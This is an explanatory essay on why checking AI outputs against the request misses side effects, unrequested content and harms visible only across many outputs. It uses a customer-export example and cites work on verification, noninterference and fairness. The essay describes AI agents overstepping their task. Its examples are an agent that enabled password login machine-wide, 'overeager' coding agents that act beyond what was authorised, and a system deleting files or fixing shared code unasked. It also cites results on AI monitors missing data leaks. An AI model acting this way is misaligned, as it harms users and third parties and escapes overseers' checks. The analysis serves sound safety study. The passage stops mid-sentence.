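# Why checking outputs against the request misses harms outside the request

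## How an output is checked against a request

People who use AI systems to write code, summarise documents or make pictures usually decide whether to accept an output by comparing it with the request. They check that the code passes its tests, the summary agrees with its source, or the picture shows what the prompt describes. This is called a conformance check. The request is what the user asked for, in words, as the system received it. Someone turns it into a specification, a set of conditions that a person or a program can check, and an output passes if it meets them all. Conformance checks catch many faults, and AI developers use them both to compare models and to train them. But an output can meet every condition and still cause harm outside the request, meaning damage done through something that no condition mentions.

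Suppose an employee of a small company asks an AI coding system for a function that exports the customer list as a CSV file (a plain text table that any spreadsheet program can open). The system writes a working function that saves the file in a public folder, where anyone on the internet can download it. The system also deletes the exports from earlier months and adds a software package, so a stranger's code now runs alongside the company's own. Three tests then pass, confirming that the file has one row per customer, that names, email addresses and phone numbers are in the right columns, and that a comma inside a name does not break the table.

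The export passes the conformance check, so it is a conforming output. The package is unrequested content, which is material in the output that nobody asked for. The deletion is a side effect, which is a change made to something else while producing the requested result.

### From request to verdict

Information is lost before the check starts, when the employee puts what she wants into words. She would object at once to a public file, but it does not occur to her to say so. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this underspecification, meaning that a prompt omits essential requirements and so leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Its example is a travel adviser whose instructions never mention visas. Writing more helps only up to a point. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that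 operate a computer, notes that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint, rule and expectation, which is infeasible and defeats the purpose of asking in plain language. People also leave out information they have in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to pass on a fully specified instruction through a chat window and passed on all of it only 34% of the time.

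A model can guess some of the requirements that a request leaves out. Yang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on 60 plausible requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model met a requirement more than 98% of the time without being told about it. The share was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. "Keep the file private" is probably one of these conditional requirements, since it matters only when the file holds something private. Stronger models guessed unstated requirements more often, so today's models presumably do better.

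The next loss occurs when someone turns the request into a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another would drop the repeated number altogether and return 1, 3, 4. Whoever writes the test has to pick a reading, and only the user can say whether it was the right one. The test writer also tends to pick conditions that are easy to state, such as those about rows and columns.

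Then a judge, which may be a test program, a person or a second AI model, compares the output with the specification. Each kind of judge examines only part of the work. For example, the three export tests open the new file, but none of them checks who else can open it or what happened to the folder where the old exports used to be.

The last step is the verdict, which reduces the results of the check to a word or a number. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) prints in full one image judge that gives a score from 0 to 10 and passes anything from 6 upwards, though at 6 some secondary requirements may be missing. A manager who reads "all tests pass" cannot tell from those words which conditions the tests checked.

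### Code, summaries and images

A software test runs a program on an input and decides whether the result is correct. Programmers call the deciding part the oracle. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that tells leap years from other years. If the function returns "false" for 1900, judging that result requires knowing that 1900 was not a leap year. They ask where that knowledge comes from when a language model writes the oracle or acts as one. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle had no specification to judge by. Some of these oracles rely on what the model learned in training. Others rely on the existing code, so they accept whatever the code already does. If the AI system in the example had derived a test from its own function, the test might well have confirmed that the file arrives in the public folder.

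Good test suites also check somewhat more than the request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives AI systems real problem reports from open-source projects, runs two sets of tests on every solution. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after a correct fix and so show that unrelated functions still work. A solution counts only if it passes every test. Regression tests would catch an export function that broke the login page if somebody had already written a test for that page, but hardly anyone writes a test to check that last year's exports still exist.

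In code review, another developer reads a change before it is merged into the shared code, usually as a "diff", which lists the added and removed lines. Review is less strict than a test but could cover much more, because a reader may notice anything. A reviewer of the export could spot both the public folder and the package in the diff. The diff would not show the deletion if the system ran it as a command on the server. Review also takes time, and Lahiri warns that developers now accept AI-written code with little or no review.

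A fidelity check usually compares a summary with its source document to establish whether the source supports each claim. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives the instruction for a model that receives the document and one sentence of the summary. The sentence is faithful only if the document directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) defines a sentence as fabricated if it does not contradict the document but follows neither from the document alone nor from the document combined with knowledge of the world. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) traces how the methods became finer, from counting shared word sequences, to using models that test whether one text implies another, to splitting a summary into single claims. Human raters often score other qualities as well. Those in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) rated informativeness,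 faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, none of which concerns harm to a reader or to a person the summary names.

For an image, developers compute a prompt-alignment score, which measures how well the picture shows what the prompt describes. In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) break each prompt into 2 to 20 yes/no questions (is there a dog, are there two, is the sofa red). A model that can read images answers them, and the weighted answers give a score between 0 and 1. Liang, Li and colleagues concede that an image can satisfy every item and still look unnatural or illogical as a whole. The questions come only from the prompt. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) requires each question to be based on facts explicitly stated there, and the judge that Chen and colleagues use is instructed to accept extra elements as long as they contradict nothing. This is sensible because a picture of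 a cat needs some background, but it means that additions have to be measured separately. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which tracks visual styles that nobody requested, has a model answer four further yes/no questions about every image, independently of the prompt.

### Accepted outputs and harmful outputs

A little set notation makes the gap precise. Count as the output everything the system delivered and everything it changed on the way. Let S be the set of all outputs that the check accepts, and H the set of all harmful outputs. The check protects against harm only if no output belongs to both:

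S ∩ H = ∅

Nothing in the way people build S keeps harmful outputs out of it. They build it from the request, condition by condition, and S contains the outputs that meet all the conditions. Each new condition removes only the outputs that fail it. For example, suppose a version of the export is in S and harms nobody. If the only change is that it also deletes the old files, which no condition mentions, the output still meets every condition and stays in S, but it is now in H as well. The same can happen with any harm whose cause the conditions don't restrict. More tests about rows and columns would not rule out the deletion, however many were added. A frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged, would rule it out here, but requests seldom contain one.

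*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) similarly treats a code specification as the set of programs that satisfy it, and expects that set to be larger than the user intended. The extra programs can't be detected from the request and the specification, because if the request had described how they differ from the intended ones, the specification would already include that difference.

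Lahiri uses two properties to measure how tight a specification is: a sound specification accepts correct results, and a complete one rejects incorrect results. To test completeness, one alters correct results and counts how many of the alterations the specification catches. This method found a gap in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was for finding the elements that two lists share, and it required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that none occur twice. An empty list meets both requirements, even when the two lists do share elements. However, the method alters only the value that a function returns, so it does not test whether a specification would catch a side effect such as a deleted file. Current results concern self-contained functions, and Lahiri lists side effects among the things they do not yet handle.

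H also depends on the surroundings. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, software safety researcher Nancy Leveson wrote that the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. The export's folder is likewise dangerous only because a web server publishes it, a fact that appears in neither the request nor the function.

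Software that met its specification was causing harm long before AI wrote code. When the brakes of an Airbus failed in an accident at Warsaw Airport, the inquiry found no error in the braking software, according to *12.2 Safety requirements* in the textbook *Software Engineering*. The program met its specification, which had left out a rare situation. Leveson argues that testing shows only that software is consistent with its requirements. She reports that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one expert's experience, not a statistical sample. It is also partly a matter of definition, since after almost any accident people can name a requirement that would have prevented it, but the difficulty is identifying that requirement beforehand.

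### Three questions about an output

Checking an output can mean answering any of three questions:

1. Is everything requested there?
2. Was everything there requested (or, in a summary, does the source support it)?
3. Is anything there harmful?

Tests and prompt-alignment scores mostly address the first question. A fidelity check addresses the second, but whether the summary omits anything important is rated separately.

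For the customer export, the answer to the first question is yes. The rows, columns and format are all correct, but checking them doesn't reveal the public folder, the package or the deletion. To answer the second question, a reviewer would have to go through everything the system produced or changed and look for the words in the request that call for it, which would expose all three. Suppose she then moves the file to a private folder, removes the package and restores the old exports, so that everything left is something the employee asked for. One customer, however, has registered under a name that begins with an equals sign, and spreadsheet programs can read such a cell as a formula. If a colleague opens the file and clicks past the warning, the formula may send other customers' data to an outside address. The employee asked for customers' names and this one was copied correctly, so a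 reviewer would find the problem only by looking for harm.

Finding unrequested content in an output doesn't establish that the output is harmful, because much unrequested content is harmless or necessary, such as an error message for when the customer list is empty. If a check flagged every addition, most of its alarms would be false.

Safety engineering routinely uses separate checks for missing functions, extra functions and hazards. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software engineering handbook, requires project managers to trace requirements forward to the design and code, which reveals missing functions, and to trace the code back to the requirements, which reveals extra ones. The handbook calls elements without a source "orphans". The team discusses whether each orphan is necessary and, if it is, adds the missing requirement. For all but the less critical classes of software,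 the rule also requires a separate trace between the requirements and the hazards of the whole system, even if the code matches the requirements perfectly.

### Two other failures

Harm outside the request is different from a mistake by the checker. Let R be the set of outputs that do what the request asks. When a checker judges wrongly, S differs from R. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 problems from a curated version of SWE-bench, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests were so narrow that they rejected correct solutions, for example by importing a function under a name that the problem description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests required functions that the description did not mention. These shares are high partly because OpenAI picked problems that models kept failing. Both flaws in the tests cause false rejections, while the empty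 list that satisfied Lahiri's "strong" specification is a false acceptance. Better tests fix both kinds of error by bringing S closer to R, but they don't catch outputs that are in both R and H, such as the customer export, which did everything the employee asked.

The other failure occurs when the request itself is harmful. If someone asks for a program that steals passwords, nearly all of R lies inside H, and the more closely the output conforms to the request, the more harmful it is. It makes sense to examine that request and refuse it, but the employee's request gives no grounds for refusal.

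Jones and colleagues make the same distinction in their study of computer-using agents. They include only benign instructions and exclude both openly harmful requests and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In one of their cases, an agent had to change a machine's remote-login settings to create an account with limited rights, and it turned on password login for the whole machine. They also exclude ordinary slips, such as when an agent means to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save". A conformance check doesn't separate slips from deliberate actions. If no condition refers to a file, the output passes whether the agent deleted the file by accident or on purpose.

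## Why a request does not say what must stay the same

The employee who asked for the customer export could have prevented the deletion by adding a sentence telling the system to leave the old exports alone. But she would have needed similar sentences for the login page, the customer database, the backups, the server's settings and her colleagues' files, and nobody writes such a list. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this difficulty the frame problem. They ran into it in the 1960s, when they tried to describe the effects of actions in logic.

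### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the problem in 1969. They wanted to prove by logic that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up the other's number in the telephone book and dialing it. The proof failed until they added the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They warned that n actions and m properties might require mn such conditions. Rivera and Meyer (2018) quote the warning in full in *AutoFrame* because it fits software so well.

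An even simpler case, moving blocks and painting blocks, appears in *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), an abstract that McCarthy wrote for a workshop. Two rules describe what the actions do: moving a block changes its location, and painting it changes its colour. Anyone who wants to prove where a block is and what colour it has after several actions also needs two rules about what the actions leave alone. The one for moving looks like this:

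colour(b, result(move(b), s)) = colour(b, s)

Here s is the situation before the move, and result(move(b), s) is the situation after it.

Suppose there are n actions and m properties, and each action changes k of the properties. Describing the changes takes nk statements. Describing everything that stays the same takes n(m − k), which is close to mn when k is small. With 10 actions, 100 properties and 2 changes per action, there are 20 statements about what changes and 980 about what stays the same. A person who hears the 20 assumes the other 980, but a test program checks only the conditions somebody wrote into it.

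### A withdrawal that empties another account

In 1993 the computer scientists Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter described the same gap in the specifications of ordinary program procedures. The title of their paper begins "And Nothing Else Changes", which most readers of a specification assume without being told. A journal article followed in 1995.

Such a specification usually consists of a precondition, which has to hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which has to hold afterwards. For a withdrawal from account a, they might be:

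precondition: 0 < amount ≤ a.balance
postcondition: a.balance = old a.balance − amount

The word "old" marks the value before the procedure ran. Suppose Anna has 500 euros in account a, Ben has 900 euros in account b, and an AI system delivers a procedure with these two instructions:

a.balance := a.balance − amount
b.balance := 0

When Anna withdraws 100 euros, her balance falls to 400, as the postcondition requires, but Ben loses everything. As with the export, more tests of the same condition would not reveal the problem. One could even prove mathematically that the procedure meets its specification for every permitted amount.

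One could add the condition "b.balance = old b.balance", and a similar one for every other account, owner and account number. Rivera and Meyer, whose own example is a deposit, note that the list would extend to the bank's address and the number of butterflies flapping their wings in Brazil. Every procedure in the program would also need another line whenever someone gave accounts a new property, such as an overdraft limit.

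Languages and tools for verifying programs use a frame clause instead, which lists what a procedure may change:

modifies a.balance

If M is the list, the clause adds the condition p = old p for every property p that is not in M. The procedure that empties Ben's account now violates its specification, and a verifier can reject it without running it. In the example with 10 actions and 100 properties, 10 clauses with 20 entries in total replace 980 statements. The clause is called "modifies" in Dafny and Spec#, "assignable" in the Java notation JML, and "modify" in a verifier for the language Eiffel. A user who asks an image editor to change "only the sky" is also stating a frame condition.

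A frame clause protects only what its list leaves out. If the programmer writes "modifies accounts" to save time, the clause allows changes to Ben's account, and the postcondition doesn't rule them out.

In all these languages, programmers write the clauses by hand and have to recheck them whenever the program changes. The developers of EiffelBase 2, a library of data structures with a full proof of correctness, told Rivera and Meyer that this was "not such a big deal". Rivera and Meyer reply that these developers are pioneers of verification, and that ordinary programmers may give up over smaller obstacles. The employee in the export example would find such clauses harder to write than any programmer would, since she probably doesn't know which files and settings the server has.

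### Deriving the clause from the code

Rivera and Meyer argue that the manual work is unnecessary, because the code already contains the information about what changes. Their tool, AutoFrame, analyses a procedure without running it and lists everything the procedure might change. The basic rule is that an assignment x := e changes x. The hard part is aliasing, where two names refer to the same object. If f and a are both names for Anna's account, an instruction that sets f.balance also changes a.balance, although a does not appear in it. AutoFrame therefore keeps a graph of which names may refer to which objects and adds every affected name to the list. For a choice such as "if C then a := c else b := c", the tool lists both a and b without evaluating C. The list may then be longer than necessary, but for a safety check that is better than leaving something out.

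Rivera and Meyer tested AutoFrame on EiffelBase 2, which has about 8,000 lines of code and 169 handwritten frame clauses. The tool reproduced all 169 exactly in about 25 seconds. It also processed a graphics library of 150,000 lines in under four minutes, but they could only spot-check those results because the library had no existing clauses to compare with. The match on EiffelBase 2 is impressive, but its developers had specified and proved the whole library, and few programs are that clean. Rivera and Meyer had no formal proof that the lists are always complete. The tool also could not handle functions whose code is unavailable or written in another language, which are common for input and output. Deleting a file normally goes through such a function, so AutoFrame might well have missed the deletion of the old exports.

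There is also a problem of principle, which Rivera and Meyer discuss under the name "Assertion Inference Paradox". A specification derived from the code has the same weakness as a test derived from it. Given the withdrawal procedure above, AutoFrame would list a.balance and b.balance as things that may change, and emptying Ben's account would then be permitted. Their answer is to compare the list with the postcondition. In every fully specified program they had seen, whatever a procedure was allowed to change also appeared in its postcondition, because anyone who wants to prove a change correct has to describe it. This gives a simple test:

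{what the code may change} ⊆ {what the postcondition mentions}

The faulty withdrawal fails, since {a.balance, b.balance} is not a subset of {a.balance}. Every procedure in EiffelBase 2 passed.

The same test would work much less well on a request in plain language, because a request mentions so little. A real withdrawal probably also writes a line in the transaction log and updates the date on which Anna last used her account. Neither appears in "take 100 euros out of my account", so the comparison would flag both along with Ben's balance, and somebody would have to decide which changes matter. The user only wants the things she cares about to stay the same, and the code contains no information about which things those are. Comparing the actual state of the system before and after a run avoids having to analyze the code, but somebody would still have to sort through the changes.

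### Outside the model

A verifier analyzes a mathematical model of the running computer, not the computer itself. The model usually covers the values of the program's variables. If V is the set of properties in the model, a frame clause requires p = old p for every p in V but not in M. It places no restriction on anything outside V.

Suppose the withdrawal procedure leaves Ben's money alone but tells a stranger his balance. Reading a variable doesn't change it, so every property in V other than Anna's balance keeps its value, and the procedure satisfies the clause "modifies a.balance". It would also satisfy the clause if it took an hour to finish, or used so much memory that nobody else could withdraw anything. Engineers can bring some of these harms into the model. For example, if they add a variable that holds all outgoing messages, the clause forbids sending any. But someone has to think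 of messages first, just as someone had to think of Ben's account.

Other harms come from the layers underneath the program. These include the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and the runtime, which is code a programming language supplies to every program for jobs such as managing memory. A proof about the program normally assumes that these layers work. Together with anything else the proof assumes, they form its trusted computing base.

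### The bugs in lean-zip

Both gaps turned up in lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proofs. In simplified form, one of the main theorems is:

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break the library. Its author first removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent would not learn the code was verified and give up, then told the agent to look for flaws. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers completed more than 105 million runs in about 19 hours.

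They found no memory flaw in the verified code, although such flaws have affected older compression software for decades. But they found two bugs outside the verified code.

One was in the ZIP header parser, which nobody had proved anything about. A header states how much compressed data follows. The agent made a 156-byte ZIP file whose header gave this size as several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The parser tried to allocate that much memory without first checking the file's size, and the program crashed. An attacker could use such a file in a denial-of-service attack to shut down a service that unpacks uploads.

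The other bug was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because it needs some space for its own records. The computer does this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero at 2^64, as an odometer does when it runs out of digits. For the largest possible n the result is:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then reads in the whole file as if it would fit, so the data can spill into neighbouring memory. This is a buffer overflow, a bug that attackers have long used to take over programs. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had it, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

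A defender of verification can reply that the proofs did not fail, and the post largely supports this reply. The parser had no proofs, and every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime. The post compares the case with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

The reply is correct about the proofs. The clean record on memory is somewhat weaker evidence for them than it looks, because the theorem above does not concern memory. The agent credited Lean's type system, which rules out whole classes of memory errors in any Lean program. The reply also doesn't help a user whose server has crashed. She wanted a library that unpacks files safely, and "proved correct" sounded like a promise of that, but the theorem applies only to files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, not to files made by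 an attacker. For reasons like this, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and to name the properties that someone has proved.

### Harms that someone can name in advance

Even if nobody specified that the parser must not crash, someone could still add that requirement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an attempt to specify such requirements for many programs at once. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

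The proofs build on existing fuzz tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 points at which OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, feeds data into the libraries. They show that the program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers put into the code). Fuzzing can try only a sample of these inputs, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The lean-zip experiment made a nine-digit number of runs.

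This kind of work used to be very slow. Experts spent years on the specification alone for the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Keles reports that Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for the 123 libraries.

The result matters here because the conditions did not come from anyone's request. Hardly any users want a program to crash or write outside its own memory, whatever they ask for, so engineers can state once that it must do neither and apply that condition to many libraries. A specification can therefore contain more than the request, and engineers can use it to rule out harms common to most software before anyone makes a request. A proof of this kind would probably have exposed the bug in lean-zip's parser, provided the model allowed for memory running out.

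Proofs about compiled code also leave less to trust, because a compiler mistake would show up in the code being checked. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers an entire compiled x86 program, including its built-in standard C library. An equally broad proof for lean-zip would also have had to deal with the Lean runtime, if the runtime was part of the same compiled file. Such proofs still rely on models of the processor and of Linux, and Keles considers the trusted part "still huge".

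None of this helps Ben, because the procedure that empties his account exits normally and touches no memory it shouldn't, so it would pass a no-crash proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses "logic bugs" to mean violations of the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Ruling out the bug in Ben's case requires a rule about who owns the money, and such rules differ from program to program.

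Language models could write these rules too, but they often get them wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several studies of this in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if experts are needed, but the figures come from other researchers. In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. The computer accepted 89.5% of the translations as well-formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, models described real distributed systems in a formal language and scored almost 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

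One of their examples shows how a proof can succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's formal version made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Since anything follows logically from an impossible premise, the false claim became provable. Similarly, if a model gave the withdrawal a precondition that no account can meet, any procedure would pass the proof, including the one that empties Ben's account. A person who reads the precondition may notice this, but a second model might miss it. In a study of specifications for Verus, a verification tool, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures, which included specifications that accepted wrong outputs.

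## The kinds of harm a conforming output can carry

The public folder, the package and the deleted exports all passed the same three tests, but an overseer would have to look in different places to find them. The package is in the delivered code, while the deletion is visible only on the server. An overseer can detect some other harms only by knowing what a reader will do with the output, or by having seen many similar outputs. Sorting harms by what an overseer must look at gives six classes, and each harm belongs to the first class whose evidence is enough to reveal it.

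One can also sort harms by the damage they do. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) defines harm as damage to third parties and distinguishes nine types, including environmental damage. This sorting helps people who record incidents, but it doesn't show an overseer where to look. Customers' phone numbers can leak through an extra column in a report, a public folder or an upload the system made while doing the task, and each of these needs a different check.

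### Harms in a single piece of work

Harm from unrequested content is the easiest kind to see, because the overseer needs only the request and the complete output. A harm belongs in this class if removing the suspicious part would eliminate it and the rest would still do everything the employee asked. The package qualifies, since most programming languages can write a CSV file without one. An extra column with customers' birth dates would also qualify, and tests that check only names, email addresses and phone numbers would accept it.

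Sometimes nobody can remove the harmful part of an output, because the harm is a property of what the employee asked for. Working code with a security hole is a typical example. The file has to include the customer whose name a spreadsheet would run as a formula. The function also has to save the file somewhere, and the harm arises because that folder is public. Both harms depend on the surroundings, so reading the output is not enough to find them. The overseer has to examine how the output behaves where people will use it, including on inputs that the tests never tried.

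Side effects lie outside the output altogether, so the overseer has to compare the files, accounts and settings before the work with those afterwards. Even this comparison can miss something, because reading a file leaves it unchanged. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, use a definition that covers both cases. They call an action "overeager" if it meets two conditions:

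1. The action is not in A, the set of actions that the request authorises "explicitly or implicitly".
2. The action changes the state of the system, or it reads from a sensitive location.

The sensitive locations are listed in advance and include the folder that holds a developer's login keys. An overseer needs a log of the system's actions, as well as the two states, to apply the definition.

Harm by omission or emphasis can occur even when every statement in an output is true. Suppose a consultant examines the export and reports that it handles 50,000 customers in four seconds, that the code is well documented and that anyone on the internet can download the files. A manager asks an AI system for a short summary, which gives only the first two findings, and he puts the export into service. Let C be the set of claims in the source and K the set of claims that the summary keeps. A fidelity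 check asks whether

K ⊆ C

and here the answer is yes. The harm comes from C \ K, the claims that the summary left out. Emphasis is even harder to check, because a summary can mention the public files in half a sentence after a paragraph of praise, and then K is complete. The overseer needs the source, and also has to know what the reader will decide on the basis of the summary.

In all these cases, the requester would probably object if she knew the facts. She may not object when the harm falls on third parties. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that follows the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes people nearby. The passenger arrives sooner and may be content. Similarly, the customer list may include people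 who have told the company not to contact them. If the marketing department uses the list for a mailing, it harms those people, even though the employee got what she asked for. An overseer has to find out whom the output affects and what they want or are entitled to, and asking the employee may not be enough. The public folder also harms customers, but an overseer can see that it is a mistake without consulting them.

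### Harms across many outputs

Some harms can't be seen in any single output. Suppose the company has an AI system answer complaints and lets it include a voucher where that seems appropriate. Every letter is polite and accurate, but 250 of the 500 letters to men contain a voucher, compared with only 150 of the 500 letters to women. Nobody could discover this from one letter, because a letter without a voucher is acceptable. The same is true of stereotyped defaults in generated images, and of traits that one model passes on to another through training data whose examples each look harmless.

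Security researchers have a precise way to describe such cases. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent each run of a system as a trace, which is the sequence of states the system goes through. The system as a whole is the set T of all traces it can produce. An ordinary rule, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", divides traces into permitted and forbidden ones. If P is the set of permitted traces, the system obeys the rule when

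T ⊆ P

An overseer can check this one trace at a time, and a single bad trace proves a violation. A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted systems, and a system obeys it when

T ∈ H

One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs. Whether a ten-second delay is acceptable then depends on how long the other runs take. Similarly, a rule that men and women should receive the vouchers equally often applies to the whole set of letters.

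### Two answers that reveal a salary

Two outputs can be enough. Suppose an AI assistant may tell employees the average salary of a team, but not what any one person earns. On Monday someone asks about the sales team, which has five members, and the assistant correctly answers 4,000 euros a month. Then Maria leaves the team. On Wednesday someone asks again, and the assistant correctly answers 3,900 euros for the remaining four. If no other salary has changed, anyone who has both answers can calculate Maria's:

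5 × 4,000 − 4 × 3,900 = 20,000 − 15,600 = 4,400

Each answer gives the user what they asked for and follows the rule about averages. An overseer who checks Wednesday's answer by itself has no reason to reject it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a general form of this problem, in which a system stores a secret split into k shares. Outputting one share is harmless, but the system must never output all k shares across its runs. Here k is 2, and the two averages are the shares.

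### Noninterference

A pair of runs can also show that a program uses information it should not. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a rule called noninterference for this purpose: what one group of users does must have no effect on what another group sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it as an experiment. Take a sequence of actions, delete those of the users whose activity must stay secret, and run the machine again. The other users must get the same outputs as before. For a program P with a secret input h and a public input l, the usual modern version is:

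P(h, l) = P(h′, l) for all h, h′ and l

Suppose the export function sorts customers by how much they owe, and the company lets a temporary worker download the file, although he is not allowed to see anyone's debts. The file lists Ben, then Anna, then Clara. The request didn't specify an order, and sorting by registration date might have produced the same one. In that case, the overseer can't tell from the file alone whether the function uses the debts. But the overseer can run the function again on a copy of the database in which only the debts are different. If Anna now comes before Ben, the two files together prove that the debts affect the order.

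The second run has to be a real one. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested language models as monitors for leaks of one customer's data to another. The models scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing, when they had to imagine the second run, but 90.0% when they received a real one and a rule for comparing the two. If the program's outputs vary at random, one pair of runs is not enough, and halving the size of the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

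Software that monitors a single run and stops it before it breaks a rule cannot enforce noninterference exactly. Schneider explains in *Enforceable Security Policies* that whether information flows from one variable to another depends partly on what happens in other possible runs, which the software never observes. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every download by the temporary worker, but he would then lose access to harmless files too.

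One pair of different outputs refutes noninterference, but a proof has to cover all pairs. Two outputs might match because the function considers only debts above 10,000 euros and the test database contains none. Clarkson and Schneider show that ordinary verification methods can prove noninterference if a violation never involves more than a fixed number of runs. For two runs, the verifier treats two copies of the program as one larger program and proves an ordinary trace property of it.

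But noninterference is often too strict. It would forbid the salary averages, because every average depends on the salaries in it. Teuber and Beckert (2023) note in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that even a good password checker violates noninterference, since it has to reveal whether the guess was right. If the policy permits averages, something else has to protect Maria. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded this "aggregation problem", the inference of secrets from permitted outputs, from their approach.

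One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M is the noisy procedure and A is any set of possible answers, it requires:

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A]

The smaller ε is, the less one person's data can affect the answer. The Survey Statistician (2026) stresses that this limit is a property of the algorithm, not of a specific output. An overseer who sees the answer "3,950 euros" cannot tell from the number whether it contains noise.

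Teuber and Beckert apply noninterference to discrimination by treating group membership as the secret input. If membership is statistically independent of the other inputs, a program that satisfies noninterference also satisfies demographic parity, which means that each outcome is equally likely for every group. But a program can satisfy demographic parity without satisfying noninterference. In one of their examples, the program receives a person's group and a second value, each either 1 or 2, and gives a positive answer only if the two are equal. If the second value is 1 for half of each group and 2 for the other half, half of each group gets a positive answer, which satisfies demographic parity. But changing only a person's group always reverses the answer, which violates noninterference.

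Statistics can also reveal differences between groups that paired runs miss. A program that never uses a person's origin passes the paired test, but its decisions may still differ between groups if it uses postcodes that are related to origin. An overseer therefore needs both kinds of evidence. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of fairness after each decision in a long sequence. *FairMon* (2026) is a tool that plots such estimates over time for existing decision systems.

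### Unrequested additions that do no harm

Unrequested content belongs to one of the six classes only if it is harmful. Suppose the system delivers the export together with a file of extra tests that nobody asked for but the employee's colleagues are glad to have. This file belongs to none of the classes. It would belong to one if the system had copied the records of ten real customers into the tests as sample data.

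A helpful bug fix is harder to judge. While writing the export, the system finds that a shared function swaps the day and the month in dates, and corrects it. This is a side effect, because the shared function is not part of the export. Usually the fix would be welcome. But if the invoicing program has been swapping the day and month back for years, the invoices now carry the wrong dates. The correction looks the same whether or not another program relies on the bug, so the overseer has to check which other programs use the function. The system could easily have avoided the risk by reporting the bug and letting the employee decide whether to fix it.

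Other side effects come with the task. The export might lock the customer database for four seconds, during which nobody can place an order. Under the definition that Qu and colleagues use, the request presumably authorises the lock implicitly, since the export can't run without it, but customers still have to wait. Saisubramanian and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with the car when every road to the destination has puddles, and someone has to weigh the task against the damage. One of their methods reduces side effects by letting the car do its main task worse, for instance by arriving later, up to a set limit. The company could similarly delay the export until night.

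"Unrequested" and "harmful" are therefore independent, in the sense that neither implies or excludes the other. The export can contain all four combinations:

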